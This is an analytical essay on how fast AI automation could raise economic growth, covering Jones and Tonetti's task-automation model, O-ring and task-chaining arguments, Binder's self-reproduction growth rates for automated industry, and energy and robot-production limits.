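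Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) offers a related thought experiment. Someone who learned in 1970 that computing would become 100 million times cheaper might have predicted that most workers would soon be obsolete, but US growth stayed at about 2% a year.

### The forecasts

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop when they model the future. Part of output funds research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output further. The same automation applies to making goods and doing research. New ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

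The model has two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

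The gap between the two cases comes down to one measure of feedback. With an elasticity of 0.3, it is roughly:

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5% is how fast people improve, the 1.43 is 1/(1 − 0.3), and the 3% is initial growth. If Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit. Private business's automation rate of 1.7% a year gives a Φ close to one, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% gives a Φ of about two. Jones and Tonetti's more exact figure for private business is 0.95, so even their cautious model eventually approaches growth of 19% a year, though only after a very long time.

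Newer simulations show faster growth. In slides for a May talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones named the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running trend toward denser computer chips. In this case, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times what the old trend would have given. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, the later version of the paper uses an elasticity of 0.2, which by itself would slow growth. Even 13% growth, which doubles output in a little under six years, is well below the threshold for explosive growth. The fast case also begins in 2020 with growth above 4%, a pace the United States has not sustained, so its dates are better read as years since growth broke from its past trend than as calendar years.

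In both cases, as in the Full Takeoff Model, investment adds to the stock of machines at once, with no build time. Some delay enters indirectly, because the historical automation rate of 1.7% counts a task only once machines were doing it. The rate therefore already reflects the time firms took to order, install and test those machines. This makes the slow case a reasonable guide if conversion steps stay as slow as they have been, but a poor one if AI shortens them.

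### Steps that must all succeed

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory concerns whether each task is done properly, rather than how much of it gets done, as in the weak-link formula. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product's quality is the quality of every step multiplied together. If a factory has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, only 36% of its output is good. Perfecting 19 of the steps raises this to 95%, and the twentieth step causes all the remaining failures.

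Perfecting the other steps also increases the benefit of improving the last one. Before, improving that step by one percentage point added 0.38 points to the share of good output. Afterwards it adds a full point, so a manager gains more than two and a half times as much good output from the same improvement.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm must complete an ordered list of steps to make anything. It can let AI run several steps in a row and have a person check only the last result. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the individual chances, and the firm reruns the chain until the result passes.

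In one example, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, so it completes the whole chain about 26% of the time. A worker spends four units of time checking each attempt at the chain, so the firm uses an average of 15.6 units to get a good result. It would use 35.4 if it assigned each step separately to either AI or the worker, whichever took less of the worker's time. Letting AI attempt a step that it usually fails therefore saves time, because checking is quick and a person no longer has to step in halfway through.

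That conclusion applies better to writing a report than to making a gearbox, because the model counts only workers' time as a cost. A failed draft wastes only the time spent checking it, whereas a failed casting also wastes metal and furnace time and may cause weeks of delay. The old O-ring logic should therefore hold more strongly in factories, and firms will want each physical step to be reliable before they remove the inspection after it.

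The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues take four steps, two easy for AI and two hard, and compare two ways of ordering them. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, but if the easy steps are adjacent, AI does both and the total time falls by about 13%. Setting up a work cell alternates between design, which AI may do well, and the physical work of fitting, wiring and measuring. Under this model, the gains would stay small until machines could do the physical work too.

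Gains can also come in jumps. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the technology's quality score reaches 0.5, then uses it for the easy step alone, and hands over both steps at about 0.92. Observers who extrapolated from the stretch between those points would underestimate the change at 0.92. So far, chains of AI-run steps are short. Using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, Demirer and colleagues found that these chains average 1.45 tasks within occupations and 1.16 within documented business processes, both longer than chance would produce.

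### Months or years?

The right elasticity of substitution depends on how long producers have to adjust. Demirer and colleagues assume no substitution between steps within a firm, because every product needs every step. The economy as a whole can still substitute, since price changes affect which firms find AI worthwhile and so shift the mix of firms. Given time, firms can also redraw jobs and retrain people. Estimates based on decades of data capture much of this adjustment, but a producer that must replace a magnet supplier by next quarter doesn't have time for it.

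Fast growth makes the short-run figure more important. Suppose a redesign that removes the need for a scarce input takes three years. If the economy grows by 3% a year, the rest of production expands by 9% in that time and the shortage is a minor problem. But if everything else doubles each year, the rest of production expands eightfold. With a weight of 5% on the scarce input and its supply fixed, total output then reaches 3.9 times its initial level at an elasticity of one-third, compared with 6.5 times at 0.61.

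Even the lower figure is average growth of 58% a year, which is still explosive. The forecast fails only if the elasticity is close to zero, if the rigid share is much larger than 5%, or if one shortage follows another. The third is the most plausible, since an economy that doubles every year will keep outgrowing suppliers that were adequate the year before. AI would probably shorten the design work needed to relieve each shortage. How much it could shorten the building and testing that follow depends on the industry, which the formula doesn't account for.

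### People, materials or waiting

The slow tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model are slow because people do them, and people improve by only about 0.5% a year. Separating ore, curing concrete and running endurance tests are slow for other reasons, so the weak-link formula fits them less well.

Where labour is scarce, workers freed from other jobs can help for a time, and robots can remove the limit. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that robots may take very long to do this. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that chess is easier to automate than walking. In Bara's model, physical work needs far more computing power than office work. If some essential physical task needs infinite computing power, people keep a permanent share of income. In a numerical example, machines can take over office work after about 11.5 years and physical work after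 92.

The 92-year figure appears to come from a unit error. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁹ per year, but uses 10²² per year in the example. With the larger figure and everything else unchanged, physical work becomes automatable after about six years. Bara's qualitative result still holds, but it depends entirely on the assumption that some essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing.

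Freed workers matter much less where materials are scarce, because output then depends on how fast mines, plants and energy supply can expand. Bayesian Investor expects such weak links, especially energy, to limit growth after 2030, once human labour no longer does.

Waiting is a different case because the formula does not include time. A fixed wait, such as the time concrete takes to cure, delays output but does not cap it, since a richer economy can run more batches in parallel. Someone who treats a six-week endurance test as a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense will therefore wrongly predict a cap on output.

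### When do the last tasks go?

Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people always keep about 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the slow case, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A forecast for 2050 therefore depends little on whether some tasks will always need a person and heavily on how fast machines take over the others.

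They expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones's talk used self-driving cars as a precedent, because more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 driverless-vehicle race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Radiologists are another precedent. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

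In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model assumes that research improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct research at whichever task was holding them back. It also leaves out AI that speeds up work on AI, and it keeps the rate at which research produces new ideas at its historical value even if AI makes scientists more productive. Coey suggests counting AI systems as a separate stock of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human workforce.

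Directed research is the strongest of these points. In the O-ring model, the reward for fixing a bottleneck grows as everything else improves. But firms had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, and machines still took over only about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Coey's case depends on AI making the search much more productive, not just better aimed. Digital workers would help most with office work, and would raise the ceiling only if software could do the remaining tasks. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

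Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement to timing. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general work around the end of this decade, AI to exceed human productivity at every task that growth requires by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti treat so carefully no longer matters once the remaining weak links are not human labour.

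People still did 19% of tasks in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's count. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share will fall to Binder's one task in 20 around 2090. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, it will get there around 2056. To get there by 2030, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year from 2023, about four times the fastest average rate that Jones and Tonetti found in any industry. An AI that can do a task raises this rate only after someone has built, installed and tested the machine that does it.

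## How fast could automated industry copy itself?

Once machines can do every task in mining, manufacturing and construction, the size of the workforce no longer limits output. Growth depends instead on how quickly mines, mills and factories can produce more mines, mills and factories. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could copy themselves. Automating research would speed up growth further, but might not be enough to raise it dramatically on its own. Estimating the growth rate means adding up what the copying requires, including what the suppliers need.

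### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems plan physical work and direct the people who do it, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the people, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about every year using existing physical technology. In the third, very small machines build molecule-scale structures and might copy themselves in days or weeks.

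The tenfold gain could be the product of several smaller ones. To illustrate with invented figures, former office workers might staff a second shift and double output, better methods might raise output per hour two and a half times, and improved equipment might double it again. Better methods would probably add less than that. Binder reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and that only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as management. The Full Takeoff Model also caps the gain from thinking alone at fourfold. Much of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from new equipment, which has to go through the same conversion steps as a robot.

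Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double faster as manufacturers gain experience, since costs in many industries fall by a fairly steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, five doublings would take about 40 months instead of 60. As with Ord's generation times, the doubling time has a minimum, set here by the time needed to cast, ship and install the parts.

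### Adding up the suppliers

Payback time understates how long automated industry would take to copy itself. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks, but it can't copy itself that quickly, because someone also has to expand the steel mill, the power station and the factory that makes the mill's rollers.

An invented example shows how much suppliers can affect the growth rate. An automated machine shop needs $0.80 of machines to produce $1 of machines a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out annually. After replacing $0.08 of worn machines, the shop has $0.92 left for expansion. Its stock grows at a rate of 0.92/0.80, or 1.15 a year, and doubles in about seven months. Now suppose each dollar of machines contains $0.40 of steel, and the mill needs $1.50 of machines for each dollar of steel it makes in a year. Producing $1 of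 machines a year then requires another $0.60 of machines at the mill, for a total of $1.40. Replacing worn machines uses $0.14, which leaves $0.86 for expansion, so including the steel mill cuts the growth rate nearly in half, to 0.61 a year.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder does this sum for 398 US industries at once. The balance is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, and D gives the replacement of worn-out capital. B gives the buildings and machines an industry needs to produce a dollar of output a year. The output left after the first two terms goes into expansion at the growth rate g. The self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is the largest g for which the equation balances with no industry's output negative. It is the fastest rate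 at which a set of industries can grow if they reinvest everything they make.

Only one mix of industries can sustain that rate, and it is very different from today's. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. The rate applies to an economy that already has this mix, and Binder separately models the years needed to reach it.

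The inputs in A come from the 2017 tables. For B and D, Binder adds government data on each industry's capital and how fast it wears out. The data include roads, water systems and public power plants, which private accounts leave out. Including these assets raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so a narrow industry, such as magnet manufacturing, gets the average for its much wider parent group.

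The result also holds outside the United States. Using a coarser 45-sector table, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems in their data. The US rate is 0.54 with this table and 0.61 with the detailed one. Coarse tables lower the estimate because they average fast-copying industries with slow ones.

### Replacing the workers

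Binder then replaces each industry's wage bill with equipment. One robot body working nearly all 8,760 hours of the year does the work of about four full-time employees, so each dollar of yearly wages for physical work is replaced by about ten cents' worth of robots. Every job, manual or not, also needs about five cents of data-centre capital per dollar of wages. The data-centre figure depends on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

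The table shows how the continuous yearly growth rate in Part 1 falls as Binder adds each cost to the ones above it. Emergency hours, which come from a US Census survey, mean wartime-style operation day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column is for operation with no stops.

| Cost added | Present hours | Emergency hours | All 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
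| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice the capital in mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and equipment | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder's main estimate is a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. Binder expects robot factories to operate somewhere between emergency hours and a full 168-hour week, so the true maximum could be higher. The lowest figure in the table, 0.23, equals growth of about 26% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. It assumes today's shift patterns and a society that consumes a good part of its output.

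If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time would rise from under 11 months to 18. Binder wrote in August 2026 that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. That is fair if the question is whether growth would be explosive, but the higher cost alone would make a forecast of yearly doubling wrong.

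Consumption matters about as much. Binder estimates its effect with a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner's growth rate is the maximum rate minus a discount for impatience, all divided by a measure of how much people dislike uneven consumption. For instance, with a discount of 0.1 and a measure of 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 gives a growth rate of about 0.33.

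Binder also gives a simpler figure, a doubling every 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. This implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 per year, which is close to the estimates that leave out mining costs and delays. With a maximum rate of 0.59, reinvesting half would give a doubling every 28 months. Binder thinks reinvesting half is conservative, because rivals who reinvest more soon pull ahead. If two equal countries have a maximum rate of 0.8, then after two years the one that reinvests everything will have about twice the output of the one that reinvests half.

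### Poorer ore and less oil

Rapid growth pushes miners into poorer deposits. If ore contains half as much metal, a mine has to crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so it needs proportionally more trucks, mills and power. Smelting costs per tonne stay about the same, because smelters receive concentrate of a standard quality whatever the ore grade.

Copper shows the effect most clearly among the bulk metals. Miners worked ore of about 2% copper in 1900 and work ore of about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so building a second copy of the world's capital would take about as much copper as has been mined to date, some 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that ore would then contain about 0.37% copper, and mining would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as it does today. In an economy ten times today's size, ore would contain about 0.15% copper,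 and mining would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne.

The calculation stops working not far below that, at around 0.1%, where copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and its atoms sit inside ordinary rock crystals. Extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Builders would switch to aluminium well before grades fell that low, as they already have for overhead power lines.

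Even so, metal mining is too small an industry to slow growth much. At the multiples Binder considers realistic for the first several doublings, poorer ore lowers the annual growth rate by about 0.02. Even a twentyfold rise in the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining would reduce it only from 0.79 to 0.75.

Multiplying the capital needs of oil and gas by five lowers the rate to 0.58, and multiplying them by 20 lowers it to 0.23. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and has roughly 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that an economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains. Factories can make liquid fuel from coal or gas, but continuing to burn fossil fuels on that scale would severely damage the climate.

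Part 1 therefore includes an economy that runs entirely on electricity. At the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. Four hours is too little to carry a solar grid through the night, as Binder has acknowledged, so 0.45 is probably too high.

The main estimate of 0.59 accounts for the move away from fossil fuels only by doubling the capital needs of mining, oil and gas, which lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. A full switch to solar and batteries would lower it much more. If construction delays then slowed the electrified economy to the same degree, its rate would be about 0.40 and its doubling time about 1.7 years, assuming no extra consumption. Growth would still be explosive, but slower than doubling every year.

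### What a delay does to compound growth

Steel in an unfinished factory produces nothing. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting two years for the factory to be finished adds about 10% to the cost of the capital. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the owner forgoes more than a doubling of output over the same two years.

Part 3 explains the effect with an economy that has one kind of capital. Let r be the rate at which capital would grow if every new machine worked immediately. When machines take time to enter service, today's additions come from the output of an earlier, smaller economy. If the economy grows at a rate g, it was smaller at that time by a factor of exp(−g × lag). The growth rate must therefore satisfy:

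g = r × exp(−g × lag)

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value for g and correct it repeatedly. With r = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, putting 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.54, putting in 0.54 gives 0.61, and further rounds settle at 0.59. With a lag of two years, g is 0.38.

| Average lag | Growth rate if r = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate if r = 1.6 | Doubling time |
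|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.98 | 8 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 15 months |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 31 months | 0.37 | 23 months |

Doubling the productivity of capital doubles the growth rate if there is no lag, but raises it by only about 44% if there is a two-year lag. Conversion steps therefore matter more as machines improve, and past a certain point, shortening the lag would raise growth more than improving the machines further.

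The formula also gives the longest average lag consistent with each forecast. With r = 0.8, output can double every year only if the average lag is under about two and a half months. Explosive growth, meaning at least 30% a year, is possible with a lag of up to about 4.3 years. If the economy consumes half its output, r is effectively 0.4, and growth falls below 30% a year once the average lag exceeds about 1.6 years.

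The average lag is shorter than the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the first beams go in a year before it opens and the last cables just before, so the average lag is about six months. Part 1 uses six months for structures and one month for equipment. Even with two years for structures, which implies four-year building projects, and six months for equipment, the rate is 0.46 before mining costs. A sceptic who relies on construction delays alone has to argue that construction would be very slow.

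### Production methods for an economy without workers

All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In Part 3, Binder asks how much the rate would rise if firms chose again, only from methods that exist or once existed.

The simplest change is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments, driver's cabs and factory bathrooms. With shortened delays, this change alone brings the rate to 0.88, and Binder is more confident in it than in the other changes.

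Firms would also make equipment cheaper and less durable, because a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy will be vastly larger long before it wears out. They would use more labour and less machinery, since robots and computing would do a worker's job for roughly 8% of today's wage. Binder expects better management to add a little more. Together these changes give about 1.28 a year.

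Automated industry could also save on machinery by using older production methods. The self-reproduction rate of the US economy has fallen by more than half since 1947 because firms replaced workers with equipment. A 1947 steel mill needs many more workers than a modern one but less capital per tonne, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. Binder lets the model pick the cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 products that are similar enough across years to compare. The rate reaches 1.12 when the comparison includes only goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes, and the only other change is removing human facilities. Adding less comparable goods and the less certain changes raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84.

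Binder's central range is one to two copies a year, which with compounding means doubling every four to eight months. The range leaves out consumption, and Binder has not recalculated depletion for the new mix of methods. If people consumed half of output, the doubling time would be roughly 8 to 17 months. The estimate of one copy a year rests on fairly solid comparisons, but reaching two depends on several uncertain changes all working at once.

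### Energy is the tightest sector

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Binder uses payback times to look for the industry that limits growth most. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to produce enough of its own output to replace the capital behind it, including the capital its suppliers use. An economy cannot keep growing faster than one divided by the payback time of any industry it needs.

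With present technology, automation and emergency hours, oil and gas extraction takes about 40 days to make back what went into building it, power generation 30, machine tools 29, and iron and steel 18. No single industry sets the limit, and the whole economy can grow at a rate of 1.15 a year. In an all-electric economy powered by today's large solar farms, this takes power generation about 19 months, which caps growth at 0.64 a year. The maximum for the whole economy is 0.48. With present technology, free energy would raise the growth rate to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

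Solar panels take a long time to produce the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder sketches a system designed to last one year, with thin plastic film instead of glass panels, and iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. Even with 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build it. Allowing for its factories and construction time, its energy supply could double about every 16 days.

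This is an upper limit set by energy alone, and the design depends on parts that nobody has made at scale. A catalyst in the batteries, for example, has to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. A year-long test would take longer than 20 doublings of the power supply, so engineers would have to trust an accelerated test or risk a mass failure. Binder also doubts that robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could double as fast as solar film.

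Living things show that much faster copying is physically possible. Some algae double in a few hours. A reader of Forethought's essay pointed out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and proposed growing large robots out of fast-breeding organisms. Binder replied that such organisms cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances, so an industrial economy couldn't run on them.

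### Which conversion steps are counted

Part 3 treats conversion steps in more detail than any of the takeoff models that start from computing power. Each product has a production time, such as three days for steel, a week for aluminium and 90 days for advanced chips, and a shipping time that depends on whether it travels by lorry, train, ship, aircraft or pipeline. Buildings have construction times, and 19 industries, including refining, chemicals and chip making, also have a start-up time once a plant is built. In the fast scenario, AI cuts most production and start-up times to about a third and speeds up shipping by a factor of 1.3 to 3. It does not shorten waits set by physics or biology, such as the curing of concrete.

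Small assumptions about such waits can have large effects. Binder gives forestry a 90-day cycle, assuming that loggers cut trees that are already standing. A 365-day cycle would change the fastest estimates by 0.15 to 0.45 a year, even though hardly anyone thinks of timber as a bottleneck for a robot economy. Builders could probably use other materials instead.

Several other delays are missing:

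- **Order queues.** As with transformers, Binder counts build times and not backlogs, although each new burst of growth could create new ones.
- **Regulation.** The fast scenario removes all permitting and administrative time. That is a political assumption, and no amount of engineering could make it true.
- **Learning to run new plants.** Outside the 19 industries with a start-up period, a new factory works at full rate as soon as it is complete. The emergency figures also come from managers describing what their existing plants could do, with experienced staff and established suppliers.
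- **Installing robots.** The lag on robots and computing equipment is zero, so designing a gripper or testing a work cell takes no time of its own.

Broad industry groups can hide a magnet shortage, and they also hide the rising cost of dysprosium. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would need four times as much mining capital per tonne of dysprosium, and one ten times the size would need seven times as much. Magnets need little dysprosium, but miners have to dig up 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths to get it. Binder's growth calculation puts dysprosium in the same category as iron, gold and silver, and uses a multiple of about 1.5 for that category. The model also treats a robot as an average of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, so a robot in the model contains no more magnet than that mixture does.

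Coarse categories can also make growth look slower, as the international comparison showed. Separately, the tables treat the United States as a closed economy that could make whatever it now imports, using American methods. To make its own rare earth magnets, the country would first have to build much of an industry, which can take years even if the finished industry would copy itself quickly.

Some of the numbers come from Anthropic's Claude. In Part 3, Claude estimated how much cheaper and shorter-lived each type of capital could become, without empirical data on how far such designs can go. Using those estimates instead of a uniform 10% reduction raises the combined rate from 1.28 to 1.41, so the central range does not depend on them. Part 4 relies on Claude more heavily, because Claude sized the plants for all 36 processes in the solar system and Binder derived their construction times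 from its lists of materials. Most of the ten key plants are between one and six times lighter than their present-day equivalents, but the transport fleet is 19 times lighter, partly because the design keeps vehicles in use far more of the time. The build times in Part 3 come mostly from industry data, although Binder wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance.

### Possible growth and probable growth

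In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an episode of Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The forum user who reposted the episode objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is an accurate description of the method, because a self-reproduction rate is a maximum that an economy reaches only with full automation, the right mix of industries and owners who keep reinvesting.

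Binder accepts much of this. In Part 1, Binder describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and concedes that the prediction may be right. The calculation is a serious challenge for economists who do expect full automation, because they would have to find something that lowers the rate by a factor of ten or more. None of the delays, ores or robot costs that Binder tested comes close.

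The arguments that people would choose such growth are weaker than the arithmetic. Binder reasons that if one state or country restricts robots, production will move to another, which will then become much richer. That makes a permanent worldwide ban hard to imagine, but it does not show that any particular country would let automated industry build power stations without permits or put most of its output into factories. Binder's fastest estimates depend on both.

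## How long would the first doubling take from today's factories?

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right factories, and no country has them yet. Construction, metals, machinery, electronics and vehicles account for about 10% of US output, compared with about 62% in the fastest-growing mix in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Hospitals and restaurants can't make lathes, so a country would have to use the few lathes it has to make more.

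Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers the years in between. Binder, a biosecurity researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, begins with a case simple enough to solve by hand.

### How much extra investment helps

Suppose investors put a share s of yearly output Y into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. After t years, the sector's capital is:

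K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once this sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs κ dollars of capital, that happens when K = κY, which takes:

t = ln(1 + gκ/s) / g

With g = 0.6 and κ = 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if investment is 13% of output and 12.5 years if it is 0.1%. Binder's own estimates for those two shares are about five and twelve years. The United States already spends roughly 13% of its output on structures, equipment and housing.

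Raising the share to 26% would save only about a year, because a sector that starts twice as large is one doubling ahead. Halving g to 0.3 would lengthen the 4.5 years to 6.9. Slower copying of machines would therefore delay the first doubling more than a shortage of willing investors would.

### The planner's route

The fuller model has 71 industries and an imaginary planner who decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows. New investment can use only what remains after firms have bought their inputs, replaced worn-out machines and supplied households. Binder keeps household consumption and net exports at today's levels throughout the transition.

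The planner's final goal hardly matters, because the best way to reach almost any distant goal is to build the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired goods near the end. This result is called the turnpike theorem, by analogy with a driver on a long trip who takes a detour to reach a motorway.

Binder tracks progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and utilities expand more slowly than the other industries that matter for growth. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them now that the planner can redirect resources from elsewhere. Power generation is already a large industry with less slack, and each extra unit of electricity needs a lot of equipment.

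| Energy output | Years after full automation, present hours | Years after full automation, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4× | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8× | 7.7 | 4.9 |

At emergency hours, the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The last is close to the steady doubling time of about one year that the 71-industry table gives at those hours. The slow start is temporary, but it lasts for years even when robots cost little and plants run day and night.

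These figures assume that every new plant starts working as soon as the planner pays for it. Binder then adds a uniform delay and a limit on the share of output that goes to investment. Each cell below gives the years to the first doubling of energy output and the additional years to the second, at emergency hours.

| Share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
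| As much as consumption allows | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

A half-year delay postpones the first doubling by about 1.7 years, probably because the planner has to build in rounds. Machine tools make more machine tools, which make the equipment for steel mills and turbine plants, which eventually supply a power station, and each round waits half a year. Conversion steps therefore add more delay at the start of an industrial boom than their individual durations.

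With half of output invested and a half-year delay, energy output grows by an average of about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. Only the second rate exceeds the threshold for explosive growth. Energy output would meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, because it completes a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling begins.

Investing more than about 70% of output does not speed up the transition, because by then the limit is how fast the industries that make capital goods can expand. Binder finds that scrapping old assets would save a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high rate of recovery. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it either serves people's present needs or, like housing, contains little that a factory could use.

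### Assumptions behind the four years

The planner begins with a mature automated economy in which robots can already do every job at Binder's assumed cost, automated construction crews are already skilled, and investment goes where it is most useful from the first day. A real economy would have to work all this out. Binder accepts that investors may take time to redirect their money and that early construction may be slower than in the mature case. But companies will probably have built many robots and power stations before AI can do every job, which would shorten the transition. Binder leaves both effects out because their size is at least as uncertain as the construction delays.

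The transition model also leaves out the poorer ore and the move away from fossil fuels, both of which lower the steady growth rate. Since energy is the slowest sector, switching to more expensive power stations could lengthen the first doubling considerably. The model omits order queues and permits too.

Binder's use of American data might make the start look too slow, because the planner has to make all additional goods at home although other countries have much larger machine-building and metal industries. Binder could not find reliable Chinese figures but expects China's economy, which uses more labour and less machinery, to copy itself somewhat faster.

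### Counting robots and gearboxes

Unlike Binder, who works down from the whole economy, Denain and Rivière (2026) work up from factories and parts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI. They ask how many robots manufacturers could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, so their estimates suit the first few years of a boom better than the later ones.

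| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

The doubling time for humanoids is the least informative. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, and output is easier to double from a few hundred units than from half a million. If the trend continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a projection that Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than their others. The doubling time for four-legged robots is more reliable, because customers use them for inspection and security. Robotic arms are the most established type, and their output has grown slowly for years, apart from a surge in the 2010s when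 China expanded its manufacturing.

#### Factories

Binder's figure of 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai plant is for construction. Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars, presumably because they include fitting out the production line. They think a Chinese company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in six to nine months, although ten to twelve months is usual. Similar projects take two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford, for example, needed eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

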